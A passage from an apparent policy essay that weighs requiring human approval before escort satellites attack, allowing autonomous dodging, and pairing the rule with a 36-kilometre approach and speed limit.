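The hardest objection to answer is that an enemy could jam an escort that has to wait for approval. The rule could allow the satellite to dodge by itself, as Starlink satellites already do, and require approval only for attacks. This would mean losing some satellites that an automatic weapon might have saved. For a communications satellite, that risk seems reasonable if it avoids a mistaken attack on a nuclear power. Requiring approval would be harder to accept for satellites that warn of nuclear attack, and for interceptors that have less than three minutes to reach a missile.

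The duty would be easiest to accept together with a limit on approaches. With a 36-kilometre limit and a speed limit, A's officers would have had two hours to look at the inspector and telephone B. If B's satellite had then ignored both limits, the officers would also have had better evidence of an attack than the network had at ten kilometres.
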